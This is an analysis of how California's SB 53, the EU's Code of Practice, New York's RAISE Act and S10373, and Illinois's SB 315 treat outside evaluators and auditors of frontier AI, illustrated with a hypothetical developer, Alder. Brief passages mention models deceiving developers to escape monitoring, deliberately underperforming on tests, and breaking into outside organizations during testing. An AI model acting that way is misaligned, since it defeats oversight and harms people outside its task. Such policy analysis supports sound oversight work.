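SB 53 does not protect external evaluators who report a violation. Its whistleblower rules apply to a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk ...". Evaluators do that sort of work, but usually as contractors or as employees of another organization. The July version of the bill covered contractors and even unpaid advisers, and barred developers from using contracts to stop evaluation firms or their staff from taking evidence of a violation to the Attorney General. Legislators removed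 the protections for contractors to reduce opposition to the bill, so a court would be unlikely to interpret the act as covering them.

In practice, an evaluator's non-disclosure agreement remains as enforceable as it was before the act. The act preserves a general California law that protects employees who report violations, but that law mainly restricts a person's own employer, and Alder does not employ the testers.

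The act also lets evaluators, like any member of the public, report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review others. Most of what evaluators find would not qualify, because three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, and the definition excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

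People on Alder's own risk team have much better protection. They can report a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and they can also report anonymously through an internal channel, after which Alder must update them monthly. If Alder punished one of them partly because of a report, it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

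### The law a year later

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing SB 53 and similar laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. In their account, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies have the power to verify the companies' claims.

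SB 53 does not give any official the right to inspect a developer's records, interview its staff or test its models. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. The Attorney General can sue over a false statement, but only after learning of it.

Singer and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and that the level of detail in frontier AI frameworks is one of the choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years. Nobody has clear authority to set that level of detail. The act lets the Department of Technology recommend new definitions and lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's, but it does not authorize either to specify what a framework must contain. Companies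 will probably decide for themselves unless the Attorney General challenges one of them or the legislature returns to the subject.

Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's working group, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served on the report's advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of the writers, has joined the Office of Emergency Services.

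### Pressure without verification

Supporters of disclosure can point to several ways it might change behavior. A large developer must now make a public statement about outside evaluators with every new frontier model, and journalists, customers and rival companies can compare these statements. The legislature found that, before the law, some developers reported much less than others. Billen told the September hearing that SB 53 would be the first law to hold companies to safety promises they had already made. Transformer adds that published policies could matter in later lawsuits, because judges and juries might use them to decide what counts as reasonable care. If most of Alder's competitors bring in outside testers, Alder will have trouble explaining to a jury why it did not.

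The objection to these disclosure rules is that they provide no way to check whether a statement is true. Transformer called enforcement without the audit "more 'trust' than 'verify'", since catching a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The working group had predicted that disclosure combined with outside verification would start a race to the top in safety, but the legislature kept only the disclosure. Disclosure may also give false comfort. A letter from the bill's own supporters quoted the working group's warning that people may mistake evaluations for assurances of safety, and a system card that mentions an outside tester without describing the tester's access makes that mistake easy.

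Disclosure probably does push companies to use outside evaluators, because reporting none is embarrassing when competitors can name three. It puts much less pressure on the quality of the testing, since a company that gave its evaluators three days can publish the same sentence as one that gave them three months. Some disclosures already go further than the law requires. In its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, METR disclosed that it had seen the unredacted draft. Developers that want credit for serious outside testing can publish that kind of detail, and readers can take its absence into account.

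Reinstating the July audit clause would have helped only partly. An auditor could have compared Alder's account of its outside testing with its contracts and access logs, a check SB 53 now lacks. But no auditor would have had to do this before 2030, and even then the public would have seen only an anonymous summary.

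## The EU Code of Practice and its external evaluators

Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to let independent outside evaluators test their most capable models before release, with some exceptions. This goes further than California's SB 53, under which a developer can report that it used no outside evaluators. The Code is voluntary, but it is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

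### What the law requires and what the Code adds

Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate their models and assess and reduce those risks. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois.

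Article 55 does not clearly require external evaluation. The memo *AI Audits* interprets the act as imposing no general external audit requirement on the providers Article 55 covers, and attributes the expectation of outside testing to the Code. The European Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025. Its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) describes one way to meet the duties in Article 55, but following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

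The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and TechInformed noted that the early list contained no Chinese companies. Many of the 21 are small firms that have never built a model with systemic risk, so the Code's commitments on external evaluators affect only a few of them.

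A company that does not sign the code must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Meta could therefore test a model entirely with its own staff and argue that this satisfies Article 55. It would lack the legal certainty that signatories get, which Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) describes as the main benefit of signing. Signatories can also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

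### When outside evaluation is expected

A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the market. The Code's appendix on independent external evaluation requires outside evaluators to take part in that assessment alongside the company's own testers. External tests must meet the same standards as internal ones. For example, evaluators should try as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a realistic attacker would, and guard against a model that deliberately underperforms.

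The requirement applies to each systemic risk separately, so a team with expertise only in virology would not cover them all. Every signatory has to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

A company must repeat the full assessment if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds, and usually every six months for its most capable models. It does not need to redo parts that are still valid, so it could presumably rely on an earlier outside test if the model had changed little.

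The first exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which the company compares with an older one, the safe reference model. The new model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or a minor gain that does not materially increase the risk.
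3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to think that the risk has grown.

The company must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also either have completed the full assessment, with its report given to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules), or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. Models released before then can therefore serve as references even if no one outside the company ever tested them.

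The second exception covers a company that looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. It must start looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. If it still has no evaluator, it can release the model, but it must account for the additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

### A flagship and its smaller sibling

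Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, has signed the Code and plans to release Alder Large, its most capable model so far. A few months later it will release Alder Small, a cheaper model trained on Alder Large's answers.

Alder Large beats every earlier Alder model on tests of biology, hacking and independent action, so Alder has no reference model for those risks and needs outside evaluators. A public call of 20 business days followed by a test of the same length would take eight weeks. Alder would also need time to sign contracts and fix whatever the evaluators found, so it should start looking for evaluators at least three months before launch.

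Alder Small would normally need no outside evaluators. But a change in its training or in how Alder releases it could alter that.

| Release | Comparison | Outside evaluation before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Large | Higher scores than any earlier Alder model | Yes |
| Alder Small | Scores no higher than Alder Large's, with equivalent safeguards | No |
| Alder Small, retrained for security work | Higher hacking scores than Alder Large | Yes, for cyberattacks |
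| Alder Small, with downloadable weights | Same scores, but users can strip out the safeguards | Probably |

Alder Large becomes a reference model only after the AI Office has its full report. The report can arrive up to 15 business days after launch if the office agrees that Alder is acting in good faith and Alder supplies an interim version. If Alder released both models on the same day without the full report, it could not rely on the comparison for Alder Small.

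If Alder later discovered that Alder Large gives real help with biological weapons, Alder Large would lose its status as a reference model. Alder would then have six months to find another reference for Alder Small or do the work it had skipped. The rule would not require Alder to withdraw Alder Small in the meantime, but a separate commitment would if Alder judged Alder Small's own risks unacceptable.

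Alder makes all of these comparisons itself. It must justify them to the AI Office, but no outsider has to check them before release. A company that releases many small updates could also compare each one with the last and ignore a minor improvement every time. The Code limits this by calling for a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but it does not cap the total improvement across a series of models.

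### Who counts as independent and qualified

An adequately qualified evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models. It must also have suitable information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets it will see. The Code gives examples of suitable backgrounds for evaluation teams in general, such as having a relevant PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or having worked in the field for three years.

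SB 1047 and SB 53 both left independence undefined. Samwald and colleagues define an independent external party as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the signatory or its affiliates. The party must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, protected by contract terms and conflict-of-interest policies.

This definition probably allows a developer to pay its evaluators. A university laboratory that gets 2% of its budget from Alder does not depend on Alder, but a consulting firm that gets 60% of its income from Alder surely does. The Code sets no threshold between them. It also has no provision for accrediting evaluators. The developer chooses them and then explains to the AI Office how they met the criteria.

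### What evaluators get

The Code promises outside evaluators the same kinds of resources as a company's internal evaluation team:

- **Access to the model.** Where appropriate, this includes the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. It can also include activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it works), gradients (which show how small changes to the model would alter its output) and logits (its raw scores for each possible next piece of text).
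- **Information.** Evaluators should get what their method requires, such as the model's standing instructions, relevant training data and the results of earlier tests.
- **Time.** The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods.
- **Computing power and support.** The budget must allow for long tests and repeats, and engineers should help to fix bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

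SB 1047 would have given an auditor a right to documents but no clear right to use the model. An evaluator under the Code could retest Alder's model for biological risk with its filter off, for about a month. However, the words "adequate" and "as appropriate" qualify most of these promises, so a company could decide that ordinary access was adequate for a particular test. The company may also run background checks on people who could access the weights of an unreleased model.

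The company must not store or analyze what evaluators type into a model, or what the model answers, without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could learn the test questions and train the next version to pass them. But a company that keeps no logs will find it harder to notice that someone has stolen an evaluator's account. METR lost an access key to attackers in 2026, and a stolen key to a model without safeguards would be much more dangerous than one to a public model. Evaluators could give permission for security logs alone, which seems a sensible compromise.

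### What the regulator and the public learn

The company must send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model reaches the market. The report describes the access and resources that outside evaluators had, unless the evaluators tell the office directly. It also explains whether and how their findings affected the decision to release the model, and includes any reports they wrote, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. If no outside evaluators took part, the company must show which exception applied. The report must be unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

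The public gets at most a summary, which signatories publish "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, with sensitive material removed. It must cover the risk assessment results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code does not specifically require it to mention outside evaluators. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, developers must tell the public the extent of outside involvement, but no official is entitled to the details. For example, if a large developer operating in both places gave its outside testers three days, it would have to report that to the AI Office but could disclose in California only that testers were involved.

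Under the Code, a signatory reviews each year whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed that framework, bringing in outside help "as appropriate". The Code does not require an annual compliance audit like the one in SB 1047, so a lapse like Alder's missing sign-off could escape outsiders' notice. The Code calls for outside security reviews only when a company's internal expertise is inadequate.

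### Free access and legal protection after release

Evaluation continues once a model is on sale. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning where available, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish criteria for choosing among applicants, and can set stricter criteria for the version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe or safer are exempt from this requirement too, so Alder would owe researchers free access to Alder Large but not to Alder Small.

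Companies may use these evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. They must not train models on the test material without permission.

Signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing someone's account. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

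1. do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
2. do not intentionally access, change or use sensitive user data unlawfully, and if they do access such data, collect only what is necessary, keep it private and delete it as soon as they legally can;
3. do not deliberately use their access to do something that seriously endangers the public;
4. do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others;
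5. follow the company's published procedure for disclosing flaws.

The company writes that last procedure, but the Code does not let it block or delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after learning of the findings. A longer delay is allowed only if it is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

This safe harbor is limited. It appears to cover only evaluators who received access through the program, so a researcher who tested the model through an ordinary account could not rely on it. It binds only the signatory, so a user whose data leaked during a test could still sue. Whether an evaluator could enforce the promise in court is also uncertain, because the Code is voluntary. The AI Office could still treat a company's lawsuit against a researcher as evidence that the company was not following the Code.

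The promise and the publication deadline appear in the measure on monitoring after release but not in the appendix on testing before release. Evaluators who work on an unreleased model may therefore remain under contracts like OpenAI's sample agreement, which requires the company's written consent before they publish a problem. The Code lets these evaluators control the publication of their reports but also respects existing confidentiality obligations, which could easily conflict with that control.

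### How the drafts changed

The first draft already required outside testing. As quoted by The Decoder, it would have had signatories ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", and it suggested the AI Office and third-party evaluators as testers. The final appendix no longer suggests the AI Office as a tester and mentions it only as a source of help for smaller companies. However, the act separately empowers the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

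In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, including one devoted to independent external assessors. The final chapter has ten commitments, none of them about external assessors. The requirement is now in an appendix and in one part of the measure on monitoring. It is less prominent there, but probably no less serious for signatories, because the commitment on risk analysis incorporates the appendix.

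The third draft asked companies to have independent outside experts evaluate these models, according to the trade association techUK (2025). This provision remained even though industry bodies had complained of "burdensome" external risk assessments, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

Companies had some reason to worry about the burden of outside testing. It can add weeks to a launch, and each evaluator who sees an unprotected model is another possible source of leaks. Qualified evaluators were also scarce, so a strict requirement would have delayed products. The exceptions in the final text reduce the burden by not requiring evaluators to retest every minor variant, and they address the shortage by allowing a company to proceed if no suitable evaluator comes forward.

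Advocates of stronger rules worried more about shallow testing. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) argues that outsiders need to examine a model's internal workings, because prompts and answers alone can miss latent risks. The Code's references to activations and gradients give Tlaie and Farrell much of what they wanted, but a company can still refuse such access if it considers it inappropriate for a given test.

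The exception for similar models is easy to defend, since scarce experts should spend their time on the models most likely to be dangerous. The exception for failed searches is harder to defend because the Code does not specify what fee or contract a company must offer. A company that offered very little money and a strict gag clause might attract no applicants and release its model anyway. It would have to explain its search to the AI Office, which could object, but perhaps only after the release.

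That exception could become more common as the number of models grows. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting said they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. If it stays the same, many more companies could compete for the same evaluators.

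### What signatories have done

Outsiders can only partly judge signatories' compliance because the full reports go to the AI Office. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) used the Code's appendices as a standard for comparing external pre-release testing at eight developers. The companies behind four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) had signed the safety chapter, but the other four, Meta and three Chinese developers, had not.

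Some signatories' published practices come close to the Code. OpenAI's terms offer some evaluators the kinds of access the Code mentions, and OpenAI does not tie payment to results, which helps keep them independent. Its right to approve what evaluators publish fits the Code less well, at least for those who test a model after release, because the Code limits how long a company can delay publication.

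The evaluators embedded in Anthropic's offices could have far better access than the Code requires. But they might fail its independence test if they relied on Anthropic for most of their income or took direction from its managers.

These examples involve well-known evaluators and may make the industry look better than it is. Brundage and colleagues found in 2026 that most evaluators still had no more access than ordinary users. The Code allows ordinary access where it is adequate for the evaluation, but such access would be hard to defend for a serious test of what a model can do without its safeguards.

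### The AI Office starts asking

Signatories had a year in which the Commission could not penalize them, until it gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The requests went to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

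In an October speech in Dublin, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that she had also urged companies to release new models only after successful safety tests. In these public remarks, the AI Office has not told companies what counts as adequate access or a genuine search for evaluators.

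OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their models broke into outside organizations during tests. Both had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts testing outside the office's authority. If they are right, the office may struggle to investigate what happens while outsiders test an unreleased model. Once the model is on the market, the office could probably still ask whether the provider had evaluated it properly.

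The office may not have enough people to check the answers in depth. The experts who led the drafting wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 staff. Shortly before enforcement began, its evaluation unit had 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing, Mätzler notes.

It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the channel as intended for people who work with AI providers. If that includes outside evaluators, an evaluator who had three days with a model could tell the AI Office if the provider claimed to have given six weeks.

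## New York's RAISE Act and the later bill on third-party verifiers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began in March 2025 with an annual audit requirement, which legislators removed before the final votes that June. The version that takes effect on January 1, 2027 only requires developers to describe how they use third parties, as California's SB 53 does. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a second bill, S10373, which would add a yearly third-party check.

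### The original audit clause

Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the RAISE Act on March 5, 2025, and Gounardes introduced the same text in the Senate three weeks later. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*, Bores wanted AI companies to have a safety plan, have a third party review it, disclose major security incidents, and not fire employees who flag risks.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the act's safety duties. The audit clause closely followed the one in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom had vetoed the previous September, with nearly the same rules on the auditor's access to documents, the signed report and the redacted public copy.

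Beyond paperwork, those safety duties required a developer to have appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. They also barred it from releasing a model that would create such a risk. As under SB 1047, an auditor would probably have had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate.

New York's bill left out some of California's controls on auditors. No agency would have written rules for them, and the bill set no penalty for an auditor who lied. But a developer that skipped the audit could have faced a large fine even if nobody was in danger. The maximum for a first violation was 5% of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models. Since the act covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on that computing, the maximum would always have exceeded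 $5 million.

### When the audit disappeared

The New York State Senate printed the final version on June 9, 2025, and both chambers passed it three days later. The final version does not require an audit. It also drops the whistleblower protections, which had covered contractors who assess risk, and the requirement that a company's safety protocol be specific enough for a third party to check. The protocol must still enable "the large developer or third party" to comply with the act, although the act no longer places any requirements on third parties.

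MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), published the week after the vote, reported that amendments had removed the audit after concerns about its cost and effectiveness. It did not identify who had raised those concerns.

Several other accounts are wrong about when the audit requirement was dropped. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* listed third-party audits among the duties in the bill that passed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) described an annual audit in the act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributed the removal of the audit to the 2026 amendments. Legislative staff in California made a similar mistake in July 2025, when they cited New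 York's supposed audit requirement to support adding one to SB 53.

The two law firms may have relied on an intermediate version of the bill. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote that developers would submit the audit report to the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, and Cooley listed the audit alongside penalties of $10 million and $30 million. The March text includes neither the agency nor the penalties. The June 9 version includes both, but not the audit. Legislators had printed an earlier set of amendments, on May 16 in the Assembly and June 3 in the Senate, according to Open States and PolicyRisk. If the firms were reading that version, the first amendments kept the audit and the June 9 version removed it. The firms could also have mixed up details from different versions.

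New York's current law does not require audits. It requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year, but the developer's own staff can do the review. The March 2025 text called for an audit every year, and some summaries incorrectly say that New York requires a single audit.

### What the act now says about third parties

Hochul signed the June version on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to rewrite it. New York governors often negotiate such "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs a bill and the legislature then passes a second one with the agreed changes. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) lists provisions that Hochul's draft removed. The list includes the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models but not an audit requirement, which is consistent with the June text. The Senate passed the rewrite 58 to 1 in January,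 and Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, as chapter 96 of that year's laws, according to PolicyRisk.

Chapter 96, published by the New York State Senate, replaced the whole RAISE Act with a text modelled on SB 53. Like SB 53, it mentions outside assessment in two places, the rules for a large developer's framework and the rules for its transparency report on each new model.

New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject. Gounardes counted this among the law's improvements on California's, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls the two states' framework and report duties identical. Alder, the hypothetical developer, would have more trouble in New York defending a framework that said only that it "may consult external experts where appropriate". A company that used no outside evaluators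 could still say so and comply.

The rewrite also removed the duty to record tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. The act still has no whistleblower rules of its own. In 2025, Bores's office argued that existing labor law already covered most of what the deleted whistleblower section did, though that law would give little protection to an evaluator who was not legally an employee.

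### The state office and its powers

The act creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which already oversees cybersecurity at financial institutions. Large developers pay for the office and must file a statement with it at least every two years, identifying their owners and contacts. The office receives incident reports and summaries of the risks posed by models that companies use internally. The Attorney General sues over most violations.

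The office can adopt rules to implement the act and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. Cooley notes that California gave no agency a similar power. New York's office could probably require Alder to disclose how long its outside testers had the model, what access they got and whether Alder paid them. California's legislators cut those details from SB 53.

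The office's power to demand more reporting probably does not let it require an audit. That power concerns information that companies hold, and a developer could point out that the legislature had considered an audit requirement and removed it. The act does not expressly let the office inspect a company's records or test its models. From 2028, however, the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report, in which it can recommend changes to the act.

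### What S10373 would require

S10373, in the text published by the New York State Senate (2026), would require every large frontier developer to hire a "third party verifier" each year. A verifier is any person, other than an affiliate of the company, whom the company engages to check its compliance with its own frontier AI framework. Its report would have to answer four questions:

1. Did the company comply with its framework, and if not, where did it fail?
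2. Where does the framework need more clarity or detail before anyone can properly assess compliance?
3. Did the company follow the law when it redacted its published documents?
4. Do the company's statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance conflict with the verifier's findings?

The questions about redactions and statements would help enforce the disclosure rules. A verifier who saw Alder's contracts and access logs could report that it had exaggerated its outside testing, and could tell whether a redacted paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

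The company would have to show the verifier everything it submits to the office, unredacted copies of its published documents, and any other reasonably necessary materials. The bill does not mention staff interviews or access to a model. But the office would have to set the level of access needed for "a meaningful assessment", which could include both.

#### Choosing and accrediting verifiers

Until the end of 2028, a company could choose its own verifier, as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. The bill does not define "financial stake". If a court took it to mean ownership, a consulting firm that earned most of its income from Alder could verify Alder's compliance during those years. A verifier's payment could never depend on the results.

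The office would have to adopt rules for accrediting verifiers by July 1, 2028, and from January 1, 2029, companies could use only accredited ones. An applicant would need staff with expertise in both corporate compliance and technical AI safety, and would have to show that it could deal with conflicts of interest. The rules would set out when the office could revoke accreditation, and the office could bar a verifier's employees from taking jobs with frontier developers for a period after they leave.

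If the office met its deadline exactly, verifiers would have six months to apply and be approved. The bill makes no exception for a shortage of verifiers, so a developer could not comply in 2029 if the office had accredited nobody. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a company that searches properly and finds no qualified evaluator can still release its model.

The office would review its rules every year and update them where necessary to account for changes in the verifier market, newly discovered gaps in verification, and new scientific understanding of catastrophic risk. For example, if verifiers kept missing violations because companies showed them only written policies, the office could require access to internal logs. This seems sensible for an industry that barely exists yet, because an agency can change a rule faster than a legislature can amend a law. But the office would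 need enough skilled staff to notice such problems.

#### Reports and penalties

Within 60 days of finishing its report, the verifier would publish a summary that leaves out anything that would endanger trade secrets or security, and the company would have to link to the summary. The company would keep the full report for at least five years. The office and the Attorney General could inspect it on request, but the company would not have to send it to them, so they could miss a serious finding if the summary did not point to it. The bill also exempts the reports from public records requests.

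The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation of the verification rules and up to $3 million for each later one. For any company large enough to be covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The bill sets no fine for verifiers, even for lying in a report. Once accreditation exists, a dishonest verifier might lose it. The bill also doesn't protect honest verifiers from lawsuits.

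The two New York proposals differ in more than their wording.

| Subject | RAISE Act, March 2025 | S10373, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider checks | Compliance with the act's safety duties | Compliance with the company's own framework, plus its redactions and statements |
| Who may do the work | A third party following best practices | Someone without a financial stake; accredited verifiers only from 2029 |
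| What the public sees | Redacted report | Summary written by the verifier |
| Largest fine for a developer's first violation | 5% of its spending on training computation | $1 million |

### Status, supporters and opponents

S10373 went to the Senate Committee on Internet and Technology in May 2026. The New York State Assembly (2026) printed a companion bill with the same text on July 29, more than two months after Gounardes introduced S10373. Assemblymember Wright requested the companion bill, which went to the Committee on Science and Technology, the first stage in the Assembly. New York bills expire when the two-year session ends at the end of December, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce an unpassed bill in January 2027.

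Gounardes and Wright back S10373 in the legislature. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* argues that the act should be amended to require independent assessment because it leaves third-party involvement "almost entirely to developer discretion". This argument supports the bill's aim, though not necessarily its details.

The fight over the RAISE Act suggests who is likely to oppose the later bill. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, Gounardes's announcement of the act, describes "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists". Some developers may find it harder to object to the later bill now that they have endorsed federal audits or agreed to hire auditors voluntarily, but they could still oppose it because they prefer a single federal rule.

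### Passing transparency first

The delay has produced a better plan for overseeing verifiers. The 2025 clause required auditors to follow best practices that hardly existed and put no agency in charge of defining them. S10373 can use the office and definitions that the RAISE Act created, as well as the documents that companies must already file. A compliance check also works better once companies have published frameworks in a common legal form. Leaving out the audit probably made the RAISE Act easier to pass, given the complaints about the audit's cost, although nobody can know whether the bill would have failed with it.

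Under the 2025 version of the RAISE Act, an auditor would have checked whether a developer met safety duties set by law. The 2026 rewrite removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and the requirement for appropriate safeguards, so a verifier under S10373 would mostly check whether the developer had kept its own promises.

Gounardes introduced S10373 more than seven months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, and the office's first annual report is not due until 2028, so the sponsors were not waiting to learn from the disclosures. To give auditors time to prepare, legislators could have passed the audit requirement in 2025 with a later start date, as Illinois did in 2026. Supporters in New York must instead win a second vote, possibly after Congress has acted on the White House's request to override state AI laws.

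## Illinois's annual audit requirement for frontier developers

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly outside audit of frontier AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Much of it follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with similar rules on frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Section 10(d) adds the compliance audit requirement that legislators removed from both bills before passing them.

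### When the duty begins

Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework begins on January 1, 2028, as does the audit duty for companies that are already large. Cooley and Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, both give 2028 as the date for the whole act. A developer that relied on that date could miss a year of incident reporting.

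Companies that become large frontier developers later get 90 days to prepare for the audit. The Illinois General Assembly defined a large frontier developer by its revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a company does not qualify in the year its revenue first passes $500 million. If Birch, a hypothetical rival of Alder that already trains frontier models, first passed that mark in 2028, it would qualify in 2029.

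| Date | What happens to Birch |
|---|---|
| During 2028 | Annual revenue passes $500 million for the first time |
| January 1, 2029 | Birch becomes a large frontier developer and needs a published framework |
| April 1, 2029 | The audit duty begins, 90 days later |
| September 1, 2029 | Birch receives its first audit report (an assumed date) |
| October 1, 2029 | Last day to publish the report and send it to the state |

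The framework has no 90-day grace period. A company with high revenue could also qualify mid-year by starting to train its first frontier model. If a large retailer began such a training run on June 1, 2028, its audit duty would begin 90 days later, on August 30.

The September date in the table is an assumption because the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The act also doesn't specify the period an audit must cover, and its requirement that a developer "annually retain" an auditor could mean once every calendar year or once every 12 months. If Alder hired its auditor in January 2028, the auditor could examine only a few days of compliance with the new framework duty. If Alder waited until December, the public might not see a report until well into 2029.

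### Who may do the audit

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the act does not define the phrase or assign anyone to write standards for AI audits. Accountants have detailed "generally accepted auditing standards" on matters such as how to plan an audit and how much evidence to collect. An AI auditor could borrow some of these, but they don't help decide whether a developer tested a model for biological risk as promised.

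The auditor must also have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Read literally, the experience requirement applies to the firm's past and not to the team it sends, so a firm that once hired a safety researcher could meet it and then send only accountants to Alder. That team might still fail the general competence requirement, but the act names no official to check the team's competence in advance.

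A developer cannot hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, so neither Alder nor its auditor can own part of the other. The act does not define "financial interest." It expressly allows a fee for the audit, so that fee is not a financial interest. But if the auditor also earned far more from advising Alder on tax, a court could decide that this income is a financial interest, or that the term covers only investments and loans.

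The act prohibits making an auditor's payment depend on the audit's results. A developer could still replace its auditor the year after an unfavorable audit, because the act lets developers choose their auditors and does not set a minimum term. It also has no waiting period before an auditor's employee can take a job at the developer.

### What the auditor can see

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. Like SB 1047, the act does not mention staff interviews or access to the model, though an auditor could argue that the audit requires them.

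In return, the developer may impose security conditions to protect trade secrets, confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It may require the auditor to work on its premises, sign a confidentiality agreement, and accept limits on taking notes and on copying, keeping or removing materials. These conditions resemble those of the supervised reading rooms that Homewood and colleagues recommended.

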